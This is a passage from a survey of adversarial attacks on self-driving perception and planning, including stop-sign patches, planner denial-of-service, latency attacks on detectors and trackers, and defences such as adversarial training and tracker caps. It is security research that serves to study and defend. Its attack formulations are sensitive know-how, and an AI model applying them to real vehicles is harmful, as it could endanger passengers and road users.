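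Wan and colleagues built a testing tool, PlanFuzz, to find such cases automatically. For each manoeuvre, they wrote down conditions under which the planner should continue, such as all stationary objects being off the road. PlanFuzz generates objects that meet these conditions, measures how close the planner is to changing its decision, and uses that measurement to choose which objects to try next. It found each flaw in an average of 46 seconds, while a conventional testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

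The team found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In a simulation of Autoware, the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes at the roadside and was still there half an hour later. In another simulation, Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it treated parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first. In a third, Apollo would not change lanes because a car was following closely behind, even though the neighbouring lane was empty.

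They also tested the roadside objects in a car park with a real Lincoln MKZ fitted with LiDAR. For safety, a person drove while the team recorded the sensor data, which they then ran through Autoware's perception and planning software. Autoware detected both objects correctly, but its planner decided to stop in every frame. The experiment shows that the flaw occurs with real sensor data, but the planner did not control the car.

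Something similar may already have happened without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones that were not blocking the road held up a Waymo vehicle for more than ten minutes. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect a planning fault, though Waymo had not published a cause. A remote operator's help made the problem worse, and Waymo had to send staff to the car.

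Wan and colleagues call these flaws "semantic denial-of-service" vulnerabilities because the passenger loses the use of the car. Perception keeps its integrity and availability, since its list of objects is correct and arrives on time. The planner loses integrity because it makes the wrong decision, though it makes it on time. Checking the objects against another sensor might help with a phantom obstacle, where perception is wrong and the planner responds correctly to what it receives, but it wouldn't help here because the objects are real.

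Only one of the nine flaws appeared to be a programming mistake. The other eight came from cautious rules about how much space to leave or what nearby road users might do. Developers cannot simply relax these rules, because a smaller margin that lets the car pass a cardboard box may be too small for a real hazard beside the road.

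## When a perception failure changes what the vehicle does

Wan and colleagues showed that a car can stop unnecessarily even when its perception is correct. Conversely, a car can still stop at the line when its detector misses the stop sign in most frames. An attack's success rate against one model therefore does not measure how dangerous the attack is on the road.

### How often researchers test the whole system

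Few researchers had tested their attacks on a whole driving system by 2022. Shen and colleagues found any system-level evaluation in only 16 of the 63 entries they surveyed, or 25.4% (papers that covered several components had more than one entry). For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. Earlier reviews had found system-level tests in 100% of studies of attacks on drones and 94% of studies of attacks on speech recognition.

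Cost is one reason for the gap. Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for a self-driving test vehicle, and researchers also need somewhere safe to run an attack meant to cause a crash. Simulators are cheaper, but each team has to modify one to suit its attack.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked specifically for attacks that researchers had traced to a vehicle failure. Their search returned 9,748 papers, and they selected 21. Most of the search results were not about such attacks, so the proportion selected can't be compared with the 2022 figures, but 21 is a small number for a field this active. The taxonomy counts increased latency, like misclassification, as a model-level failure. A system-level failure occurs only when the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements.

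### Stop signs in a closed loop

Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform called PASS to make system-level tests easier, and tried it on three stop-sign attacks, by Chen and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues. The simulated car approached a junction under 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

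All three attacks did well against the detectors. Chen and colleagues' sign, for example, fooled its detector in over 90% of frames within 10 metres. But that sign made the car cross the stop line only at 10 miles per hour, and the other two attacks didn't do so in any of the 45 combinations.

The difference came from the tracker, which added a sign after four frames and dropped it only after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds at 20 frames per second. The detector usually found the sign at a distance, and by the time the attack became effective, the planner had already committed to stopping.

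Speed matters because of braking distance. Braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the simulated car needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, but only 3 metres from 10. At the higher speed, it must start braking well before the last 10 metres, where the attack works best, while driving more slowly gives the attack many more frames in which to make the tracker drop the sign.

Shen and colleagues checked the simulator against 20 recordings of real drives past Chen and colleagues' sign. The simulated and real detection results had an average correlation of 0.75, which is good evidence that the simulated images are realistic for that attack. The test of Zhao, Zhu and colleagues' attack is weaker because Shen and colleagues could not reproduce it at full strength. Instead, they removed detections at random, at the rates the original paper reported for each distance. Even at the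 highest rate, 94%, a given run of 40 frames would contain no detections only 8% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, so the simulation may have made this attack look less dangerous than it is.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) put full-size printed signs beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4, along the path a car would take. Earlier experimenters had usually moved the camera straight towards the sign. The team measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then simulated a car that detected it at those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and controllers that included one from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

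They tested five combinations of attack and detector, including a newer attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and never crossed the stop line. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues against YOLO v2 had the highest component-level success rate, at 71.2%.

That 71.2% is misleading, as the detection rates at each distance show.

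| Distance from the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the average share of misses over nine distance ranges, four of which fall in the last row. By the same calculation, YOLO v2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Most of the apparent success came from distances at which YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign.

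The attack by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues on YOLO v3 had a clearer effect, cutting the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres. But by the team's figures, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore already following the sign before the car had to brake. Even if the misses were clustered, they would not help the attacker much, because there were so few at 15 to 20 metres.

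Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the failures to two faults in how earlier researchers had designed their patterns, so the failures don't prove that a stop-sign attack can't work. The designers had trained on a mix of sign sizes that did not match what a camera sees as a car approaches, and had ignored the car's braking distance and the rest of its software. Their own method, SysAdv, corrects both faults and raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%. That result also comes from simulation, but it suggests that many earlier attacks failed because their designers had optimised for the wrong objective.

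### Tests on commercial cars

Research detectors may also differ from the ones manufacturers install. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

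The attacker in this study could not see inside the cars' software, so the team designed patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them to fool the cars' detectors too. They used three hiding attacks (by Eykholt and colleagues, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, and from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*) on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations to test. A person drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

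Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate, meaning the success rate on models other than the ones the patterns were designed for, of 51.6%. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%. A transfer rate measured on research models is evidently a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a particular car, and can be too high or too low.

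The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, so it assumes that one model represents a whole brand. The tests also checked only what the dashboard displayed, since the driver was in control and no car had to act on what it recognised.

### How sign memory changes the odds

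While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, those three cars responded as if the sign were still there, and they dropped it from memory only after passing its position. The trackers described in earlier research drop a missing object within about three seconds.

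With such a memory, a single detection is enough to store a sign, so a hiding attack has to succeed whenever the car could recognise the sign, whereas a creation attack has to succeed only once. Suppose a sign is in view for ten frames and each frame is an independent trial. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames then succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a creation attack that works in 10% of frames succeeds at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

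Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach to the sign into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees. If *f*<sub>j</sub> is the attack's success rate in stretch *j*, then

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{creation} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to memorise a sign. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second has an average success rate of 50%. As a hiding attack, it never works. As a creation attack, it always does.

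The team repeated the three hiding attacks outdoors against the detectors they were designed for and applied the formula to the results. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorising times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
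| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For creation attacks, accounting for the car's memory raises the estimated success rate instead. The creation attack of Zhao, Zhu and colleagues has an estimated success rate of 87.6% with full knowledge of the detector and 64.2% when transferred to other models. Judged frame by frame, their hiding attack had looked about three times as effective as their creation attack. Some refinements also add little against a car with memory. Their nested pattern raised the average success rate of a creation attack by 22 percentage points, but the estimate for a car with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

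These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car accepts a new sign. The tracker in PASS needed four frames. If a car needs four detections in a row, the creation attack that works in 10% of frames has less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding within ten frames, and the hiding attack that works in 90% of frames almost always succeeds. The experiments showed that three of the cars accept a sign within one second, but a typical camera captures 20 or more frames in that time. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether a single false frame would be enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not try creation attacks on the four cars.

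Memory of detected signs also cannot explain every failed attack. The one car without it resisted every attack on the stop sign, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Something else must have protected the first car. Its detector may have differed too much from the public ones for the attack patterns to transfer.

The low speed of the tests probably also helped the cars, because a slow car with sign memory has more chances to recognise a sign. If the car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 22 chances at 5 miles per hour and about three at 35. An attack with an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for the whole approach less than 1% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 49% of the time at 35. In PASS, a slow approach helped the attack instead, because the tracker dropped a sign from memory after two seconds and the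 attack had time to continue past that limit.

### Attacks on complete driving agents

Stop-sign tests cover one object and one manoeuvre. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked whole driving programs, or agents, in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested NEAT, TCP and Rails, three open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that runs in the CARLA simulator. They ran each agent exactly as its developers had submitted it.

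The attacker knows the parameters of the model that processes camera images but not the rest of the agent, and places a printed patch on a road, a sign or a building. One kind of patch is meant to stop the car and the other to steer it out of its lane. Some agents' models output brake and steering commands directly, in which case a stopping patch simply maximises braking. Others output waypoints, a list of positions (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) that the car should pass through, measured from where it is now. For these, the attacker minimises

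$$L_{\text{stop}} = \sum_i \lVert (x_i, y_i) \rVert^2$$

This pulls all the waypoints towards the car, so that the planned path goes nowhere.

Stopping patches often worked on more than one agent. Steering patches needed more tailoring, because misleading the model did not always change the car's course. An agent that uses waypoints passes them to a PID controller, a standard control algorithm that calculates steering and throttle from the difference between the car's current heading and its intended one. NEAT and TCP also have a rule that compares the waypoints with the next GPS point on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the GPS point. Wong and colleagues found that controllers and rules like these could keep the car on course even when a patch had misled the model. Rails has no such check, because it does not use GPS points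 and its model outputs control commands directly.

The GPS rule replaces only the steering angle, so it can't help a car whose waypoints keep it stationary. This may be partly why stopping patches carried over more easily. An attacker could also try to bend the path by less than the rule's threshold, since a small steering error can still take a car out of its lane if it lasts. The three agents are research entries that no company uses on the road, so the study provides little evidence of how often a commercial car would resist. But it shows that simple code outside the neural network can determine whether an attack on the network changes what the car does.

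### When a delay becomes dangerous

Whether a latency attack causes a failure also depends on six features of the surrounding system, which Gu and colleagues list in their survey. Suppose, for example, that a car normally takes 100 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a braking command, and the deadline is 150 milliseconds.

The first feature is how much of that time the attacked stage takes up. If the stage normally takes *T*<sub>stage</sub> and the attack multiplies this by *k*, the total time rises from *T* to

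$$T' = T + (k-1)\,T_{\text{stage}}$$

In a pipeline that takes 100 milliseconds, slowing a 2-millisecond NMS stage tenfold raises the total to 118 milliseconds, while slowing a 20-millisecond tracker tenfold raises it to 280. This calculation applies only to stages on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must finish before the car can respond.

Slack, the spare time before the deadline, is 50 milliseconds here. The attack on NMS adds 18 milliseconds, which does no harm. If the same software normally took 140 milliseconds on a cheaper computer, those 18 milliseconds would make it miss the deadline. With too little slack, a system can miss deadlines even when an attack barely slows it, as Gu and colleagues saw in the *TrackFlood* tests with BoT-SORT.

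Existing time limits can cut an attack short. If the software stops the tracker after 40 milliseconds, the total time under attack is 120 milliseconds instead of 280, but the tracker has not finished, so the planner may get no new object list for that frame. The limit keeps the rest of the system on time but does not restore the tracker's availability.

Even small delays can build up if the software queues frames. If a frame arrives every 33 milliseconds and takes 40 to process, the output is a second late after 150 frames, or about five seconds of video.

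Shared hardware spreads the problem to components the attacker never targeted. A very large number of candidate boxes might occupy a graphics processor that localization also needs, so the car's position estimate could be late even if the detector itself has time to spare.

The last feature is the fallback, which is what the system does when a result is late. It might reuse the previous list, use the tracker's velocities to estimate where everything has moved, slow down, or hand over to a person. Reusing an old list is usually harmless for one frame but can be dangerous for a second. A fallback that stops the car avoids this danger but gives the attacker another way to immobilize it.

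### How strong the evidence on latency is

The attacks on NMS have been challenged most directly. *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) concludes that, in their current form, these attacks are "just fantasy". The paper introduces an evaluation framework, EVADE, and uses it to test leading attacks under realistic conditions. The tests covered several hardware platforms, several model file formats, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster. The attacks did not produce the slowdowns claimed in their original papers and did not transfer to other models, even within the same family. The delays that did occur were short enough for later stages of the system to tolerate.

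Some of this fits the attackers' own results. Shapira and colleagues had already found that a pattern made for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. The size of the slowdown is harder to reconcile with Overload, which made detectors on a small embedded computer take 11 to 13 times as long. Differences in software are a likely cause, since some programs run NMS more efficiently than others. A manufacturer would normally use optimised software, so the newer tests are probably closer to a real car.

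The verdict applies only to attacks on NMS. In SlowPerception's car-park tests, tracking accounted for about 99% of the delay, so a faster version of NMS would hardly have helped. The tracker's memory of lost objects defeated most of the stop-sign attacks in PASS, but SlowTrack fills that same memory with phantoms. Keeping lost objects for longer makes real ones harder to hide, but it also lets a latency attack fill the tracker with more phantoms.

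The best evidence that late perception can cause a crash is still Ma and colleagues' simulations of SlowTrack and SlowPerception, which added measured delays to the driving software but left out the phantom objects. *Can't Slow me Down* therefore overstates SlowTrack's result when it describes the 95% crash rate as the effect of "executing latency attacks on camera-based autonomous driving systems".

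## Defences and the property each protects

Most defences protect either the content or the timing of perception's output, and every defence that runs while the car is driving uses some of the time available to process each frame. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers, of which 115 proposed, compared or surveyed defences. Only 33 of these were specific to autonomous systems. The rest came from general computer vision, where a slow defence may do no harm. The review therefore scores defences on real-time capability and on how well they adapt to new threats.

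Test results also depend on what the attacker knows. Suppose a defence gives each image an alarm score *A*. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, can look for a change that causes an error without raising the alarm:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda\, A(x+\delta)$$

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

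### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares perception data with something that should agree with it. If the camera reports a car, the LiDAR should return points from the same place. If a pedestrian appears to move 1 metre between two frames at 30 frames per second, their speed would be an impossible 108 kilometres per hour. A solid car also blocks laser pulses, so LiDAR points directly behind a reported car suggest that the car isn't there. Trackers and sign memory incidentally provide some of the same protection.

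*AD²* checks the camera images because an end-to-end model may have no bounding boxes or class scores to compare. Its network takes two consecutive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. One part checks for inconsistencies between the cameras, and another checks for inconsistencies between the frames. The network then labels the current frame as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added digitally.

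In the CARLA simulator, the detection network labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor. The test used a different route from the training data but the same three attacks, so the result does not show that the network would detect a fourth. When the team tried to separate attacked images from clean ones without training on the attacks, they could distinguish only the blurred images. The network raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but that is compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

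The team assumed that attackers did not know about the check. They argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument does not apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

A system can also restrict what the car may do. Interfuser, one of the two driving agents in the same study, has a safety controller that constrains its commands, and the attacks generally harmed it less than they harmed the other agent, TransFuser. However, with no attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily. The size of this drawback is uncertain because the study used a single 1,130-metre route, which Interfuser finished in several attacked runs.

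### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. The attacker's maximisation becomes the inner part of the developer's problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at each step and then adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors the attack causes. Training takes longer, but the finished network is the same size, so it runs just as fast on the road.

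*Can't Slow me Down*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, applies this to latency attacks with a method called Underload. The team found that phantom boxes appear first in the background, where smaller changes are enough to create them, so they concentrated the training attacks there. Training continues until the number of candidate boxes under attack, *n*, is low enough for the computer that will run the detector:

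$$\alpha\frac{n^2}{S_{\text{IoU}}} + \beta\frac{n}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

*T* is the time available for each frame, and *T*<sub>network</sub> is the time the neural network takes. *S*<sub>IoU</sub> is the speed at which the computer calculates overlaps between boxes, *B* is the rate at which it moves data between its graphics and main processors, and α and β are constants. The bottleneck was calculating overlaps on small embedded computers and moving data on desktop graphics processors.

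On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The paper's headline accuracy loss on clean images is 4.4 percentage points. Both results come from a collection of general photographs. Accuracy fell much further on BDD, a collection of driving images. The figures below are mean average precision in per cent.

| Detector | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, Underload | Overload attack, ordinary training | Overload attack, Underload |
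|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | 30.4 | 18.3 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| YOLOv5s | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The last two columns show that a defence designed to protect timing also made the output more accurate under attack. Defences designed to protect accuracy may also help protect timing. Two earlier forms of adversarial training, neither designed for latency attacks, gave YOLOv5s 24.5% and 25.8% accuracy under the same attack, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean images. The main tests used three published attacks and did not include one tailored to Underload's focus on the background.

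### Cleaning the image

Other defences try to remove an attack before the image reaches the detector. If the attack is a patch, the software can look for a region with unusual texture, or one that changes implausibly between frames, and blank it out. If the change covers the whole image, a generative model can rebuild the picture. Even JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail that attacks rely on.

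*Latency NMS Attacks* tested two defences, the purifier PDM-Pure and JPEG compression, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. Four latency attacks had made a YOLOv8 detector output between 152 and 300 boxes. PDM-Pure reduced this to 5, the normal number for those images. JPEG compression did nearly as well against three of the attacks but left 55 boxes under the fourth, Overload. The tests did not measure time, and a generative purifier may itself be too slow to run on every frame. Randomly resizing the image is much simpler, and in another study it cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 detector by up to 90%.

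An attacker who knows that a system cleans its input images can design a change that survives the cleaning. The survey reports a test of this on a device that sends images to a cloud server when it is unsure of its answer. These adaptive attacks defeated all 12 cleaning methods, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and made the device send at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the server. The device was not a car, but the result is a reason to doubt cleaning methods that researchers have tested only against attackers who don't expect them.

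### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in the set *S* can alter the model's output. The proof also covers adaptive attackers, provided they stay within *S*.

A traffic-sign classifier can provide such a proof by dividing the image into strips, classifying each strip separately and taking a vote. If a patch can touch at most *k* strips, it can move at most *k* votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 2*k* votes. Suppose there are 30 strips, a patch can touch five, and "stop sign" wins by 22 votes to 8. The worst possible attack leaves it ahead by 17 to 13. If it had won by only 19 to 11, an attack could reverse the result, so the software could not certify the answer.

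This protection is slow. If each strip takes 2 milliseconds and the computer processes them one after another, the vote takes 60 milliseconds. The software also needs a fallback for when it cannot certify an answer. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker can deliberately cause this, forcing a system designed to abstain to keep abstaining. The certificate therefore protects the label's integrity but does not guarantee that the car gets a usable answer.

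### Caps on work and caps on results

A cap protects timing without having to recognise an attack, but its effect depends on where it is placed. The survey distinguishes admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it.

With 20,000 candidate boxes, an admission cap that admits only the 1,000 most confident to NMS reduces the number of pairs to compare from about 200 million to 500,000. The Ultralytics limit of 300 boxes is an emission cap, applied after NMS, so it reduces only the tracker's work. It would also reduce NMS work if NMS stopped after keeping 300 boxes, which would take at most 6 million comparisons.

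*Latency NMS Attacks* also tested an emission cap, which limits how many boxes the detector outputs. Lowering the Ultralytics limit from 300 boxes to 10 left 6 to 8 boxes under the same four attacks. This reduces the number of detections the tracker receives in each frame, but it does not show that NMS ran faster. A limit of 10 suited the test photographs, but a busy street can contain more than ten road users.

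### What TrackFlood's cap restored and discarded

In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues put an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. The cap passes on only the *K* most confident detections in each frame. A second version divides the image into a grid and admits at most three detections from each cell, so that phantoms spread across the image cannot all get through.

They tested both versions with ByteTrack against their attack at 8/255. For each cap, the table shows the share of detections kept in unattacked frames and the total processing time under attack relative to normal.

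| Detector | Cap | Detections kept | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 20 per frame | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 per frame | 42% | 1.01 times |
| RT-DETR | 3 per grid cell | 33% | 1.04 times |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 per frame | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 per frame | 67% | 1.03 times |
| YOLO26 | 3 per grid cell | 88% | 1.09 times |

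The cap brought RT-DETR's processing time almost back to normal, but it discarded 58% of the detections in clean frames. The team did not check whether detections were correct, so some of those discarded may have been the detector's own mistakes. The benefit was small, since ByteTrack had missed no deadlines at this attack strength even without the cap. A cap might be more worthwhile against a stronger attack, but the team did not test this.

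They also did not test an attacker who knew the value of *K*. Such an attacker could give phantom objects higher confidence than real ones, so that the cap kept the phantoms and discarded the real ones. Phantoms could still build up in the tracker's memory, as they do under SlowTrack.

### Caps inside the tracker

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) addresses this build-up by capping how many tracks and detections enter each of the three steps ByteTrack uses to match detections to tracks. The caps are based on the numbers seen in ordinary video. In the main test, they allowed at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairings per frame, however many phantoms the attacker created. TrackShield also checks for unusual numbers of tracks and detections. If it finds them, it limits how many new tracks can start, and if the anomaly persists, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly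 matched.

The team tested it against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The whole system took more than 33 milliseconds even without an attack, so they used a 50-millisecond deadline.

| Condition | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| No attack, full defence | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
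| Attack, full defence | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

TrackShield almost completely restored the timing, but the tracker's output was nearly empty. In a separate replay of the video, the team compared the output with 12,075 labelled boxes around real people. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of them and added 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it added only 36 false boxes but missed 12,047 of the real ones (99.8%), so a planner using this output would treat the road as clear.

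The tracker misses real boxes partly because TrackShield deletes every new track while it classifies an anomaly as persistent. A new track automatically meets two of its three criteria for suspicion. TrackShield would therefore delete the track of a pedestrian who stepped into the road at that moment. When the team exempted tracks in their first frame and relaxed one criterion, the tracker still missed over 95% of the real boxes, so the deletion rule is not the only cause.

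The caps also protect only the steps they cover. The team tried a version of TrackShield with BoT-SORT, which in this test also analysed the appearance of every detection. Tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, and nearly all of the remaining time went to appearance analysis, which ran before the caps applied. An adaptive attacker could target such uncapped steps. The team acknowledges this but tested only attacks designed for the undefended system.

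### Deadline monitors and fallbacks

A deadline monitor measures processing time and responds when a result is late, whatever the cause. It cannot distinguish an attack from an overheated processor or another program using the same hardware, so TrackShield monitors counts instead of times. A deadline monitor for the whole system is still useful, because an attacker could stay just below the limit at every stage and make the total processing time too long.

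A monitor that stops a late computation also needs a fallback. *AD²* suggests a backup controller with prepared actions, such as parking safely, but leaves the controller's design to future work.

In the TrackShield replay, at least one cap took effect in every attacked frame, but also in 11% of clean frames. The anomaly monitor responded in 95% of attacked frames and 5% of clean ones. Either signal might justify slowing briefly, but with this many false alarms, a car that stopped every time would be unusable.

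### A frame budget of 33 milliseconds

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real car. A system has 33 milliseconds for each frame. The detector and other fixed work take 21 milliseconds, and the tracker takes 0.25 milliseconds per detection. The designer adds a consistency check that compares every detection with the LiDAR data and takes 0.20 milliseconds per detection. With *n* detections, the system meets its deadline if

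$$21 + (0.25 + 0.20)\,n \le 33$$

The check lowers the limit from 48 detections to 26, so the designer adds an admission cap of 26, which applies before the check and the tracker.

| Scene | Detections | No check, no cap | Check only | Check and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 20 | 26.0 ms | 30.0 ms | 30.0 ms |
| Crowded junction | 35 | 29.8 ms | 36.8 ms | 32.7 ms, 9 discarded |
| Quiet road with 40 phantoms | 60 | 36.0 ms | 48.0 ms | 32.7 ms, 34 discarded |

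At the crowded junction, the check makes the system miss its deadline even when there is no attack. The cap restores the timing by discarding the nine least confident detections, which could include a pedestrian partly hidden by a parked car.

During an attack, the check adds to the delay because it also has to process the phantoms. The cap limits that delay, but if the phantoms have a confidence of 0.6 and a real pedestrian has 0.4, the cap discards the pedestrian before the check can identify the phantoms. Running the check first would not help, because checking 60 detections takes 12 milliseconds and leaves no time for the tracker.

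The designer could buy a faster computer or exempt pedestrians from the cap. Gu and colleagues warn in *TrackFlood* that attackers could exploit such an exemption, for example by making all their phantoms look like pedestrians.

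## Does research neglect availability, and does it matter?

The complaint that researchers neglect availability rests on three premises:

- Almost all published attacks on driving perception target integrity.
- A loss of availability can do as much harm as a loss of integrity.
- Attackers can cause that loss through perception.

The complaint that research neglects availability is justified only if availability attacks get little study, late perception is dangerous, and attackers can cause delays on purpose. If late perception does little harm, researchers who concentrate on wrong perception are working on the more dangerous problem. If late perception is dangerous but nobody can cause it on purpose, it is a matter for safety engineers, not security researchers.

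### Recounting the 2022 review

The 96.3% figure comes from Shen and colleagues' table of 48 attack papers. A paper that attacked several components has several entries, and the percentages imply 54 entries in all. Of these, 52 concern integrity, two confidentiality and none availability. The confidentiality attacks extract a vehicle's location and its identification number.

Shen and colleagues searched the leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. Those dates probably explain their count of zero better than their exclusion of digital attacks with no argument for feasibility on a vehicle. The exclusion could have removed early latency research, most of which involved editing recorded images, but there was little to remove because Phantom Sponges, which opened this line of work on camera detectors, appeared only in 2022. The dates also rule out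 the 2015 and 2016 experiments on blinding and jamming sensors.

The count also depends on the definition of availability. Four of the 52 integrity attacks aim to degrade mobility, three with a false obstacle and one with a permanent red light. Someone who classifies attacks by the service the passenger loses would count these four as availability attacks.

| Property | Published count | Count if an immobilised car is a loss of availability |
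|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 52 (96.3%) | 48 (88.9%) |
| Availability | 0 (0%) | 4 (7.4%) |
| Confidentiality | 2 (3.7%) | 2 (3.7%) |

Even 7.4% may be too low under that definition. Nassi and colleagues stopped a car with phantoms, and a radar attack in the same table created fake obstacles, but neither is among the four. The stricter definition counts an attack against availability only if a component missed its deadline or produced no output. Under it, all four remain integrity attacks and the availability count returns to zero, so integrity dominates under both definitions.

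Shen and colleagues compare their count with a review of 19 attacks on drones. They report that 11 of the 19 (57.9%) targeted integrity or safety and 6 (31.6%) targeted confidentiality or privacy. For availability they print "88.9% (8/19)", which cannot be right. Eight out of 19 is 42.1%, and no whole number out of 19 gives 88.9%. Eight out of nine does, so they may have divided by nine instead of 19. If the count of eight is correct, drone researchers still studied availability far more often than driving researchers did, but at less than half the printed rate.

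Like the attacks, the defences in the review suggest that research neglects availability. Shen and colleagues checked whether each of nine defences added noticeable processing time. Four did not, and one, which compares stereo camera images with LiDAR, could not keep up with the sensors' frame rate. The papers on the other four did not contain enough information to tell. Researchers who propose a defence for a real-time system without reporting how long it takes are also neglecting availability, and counting attacks would not reveal this.

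### Reviews and papers since 2022

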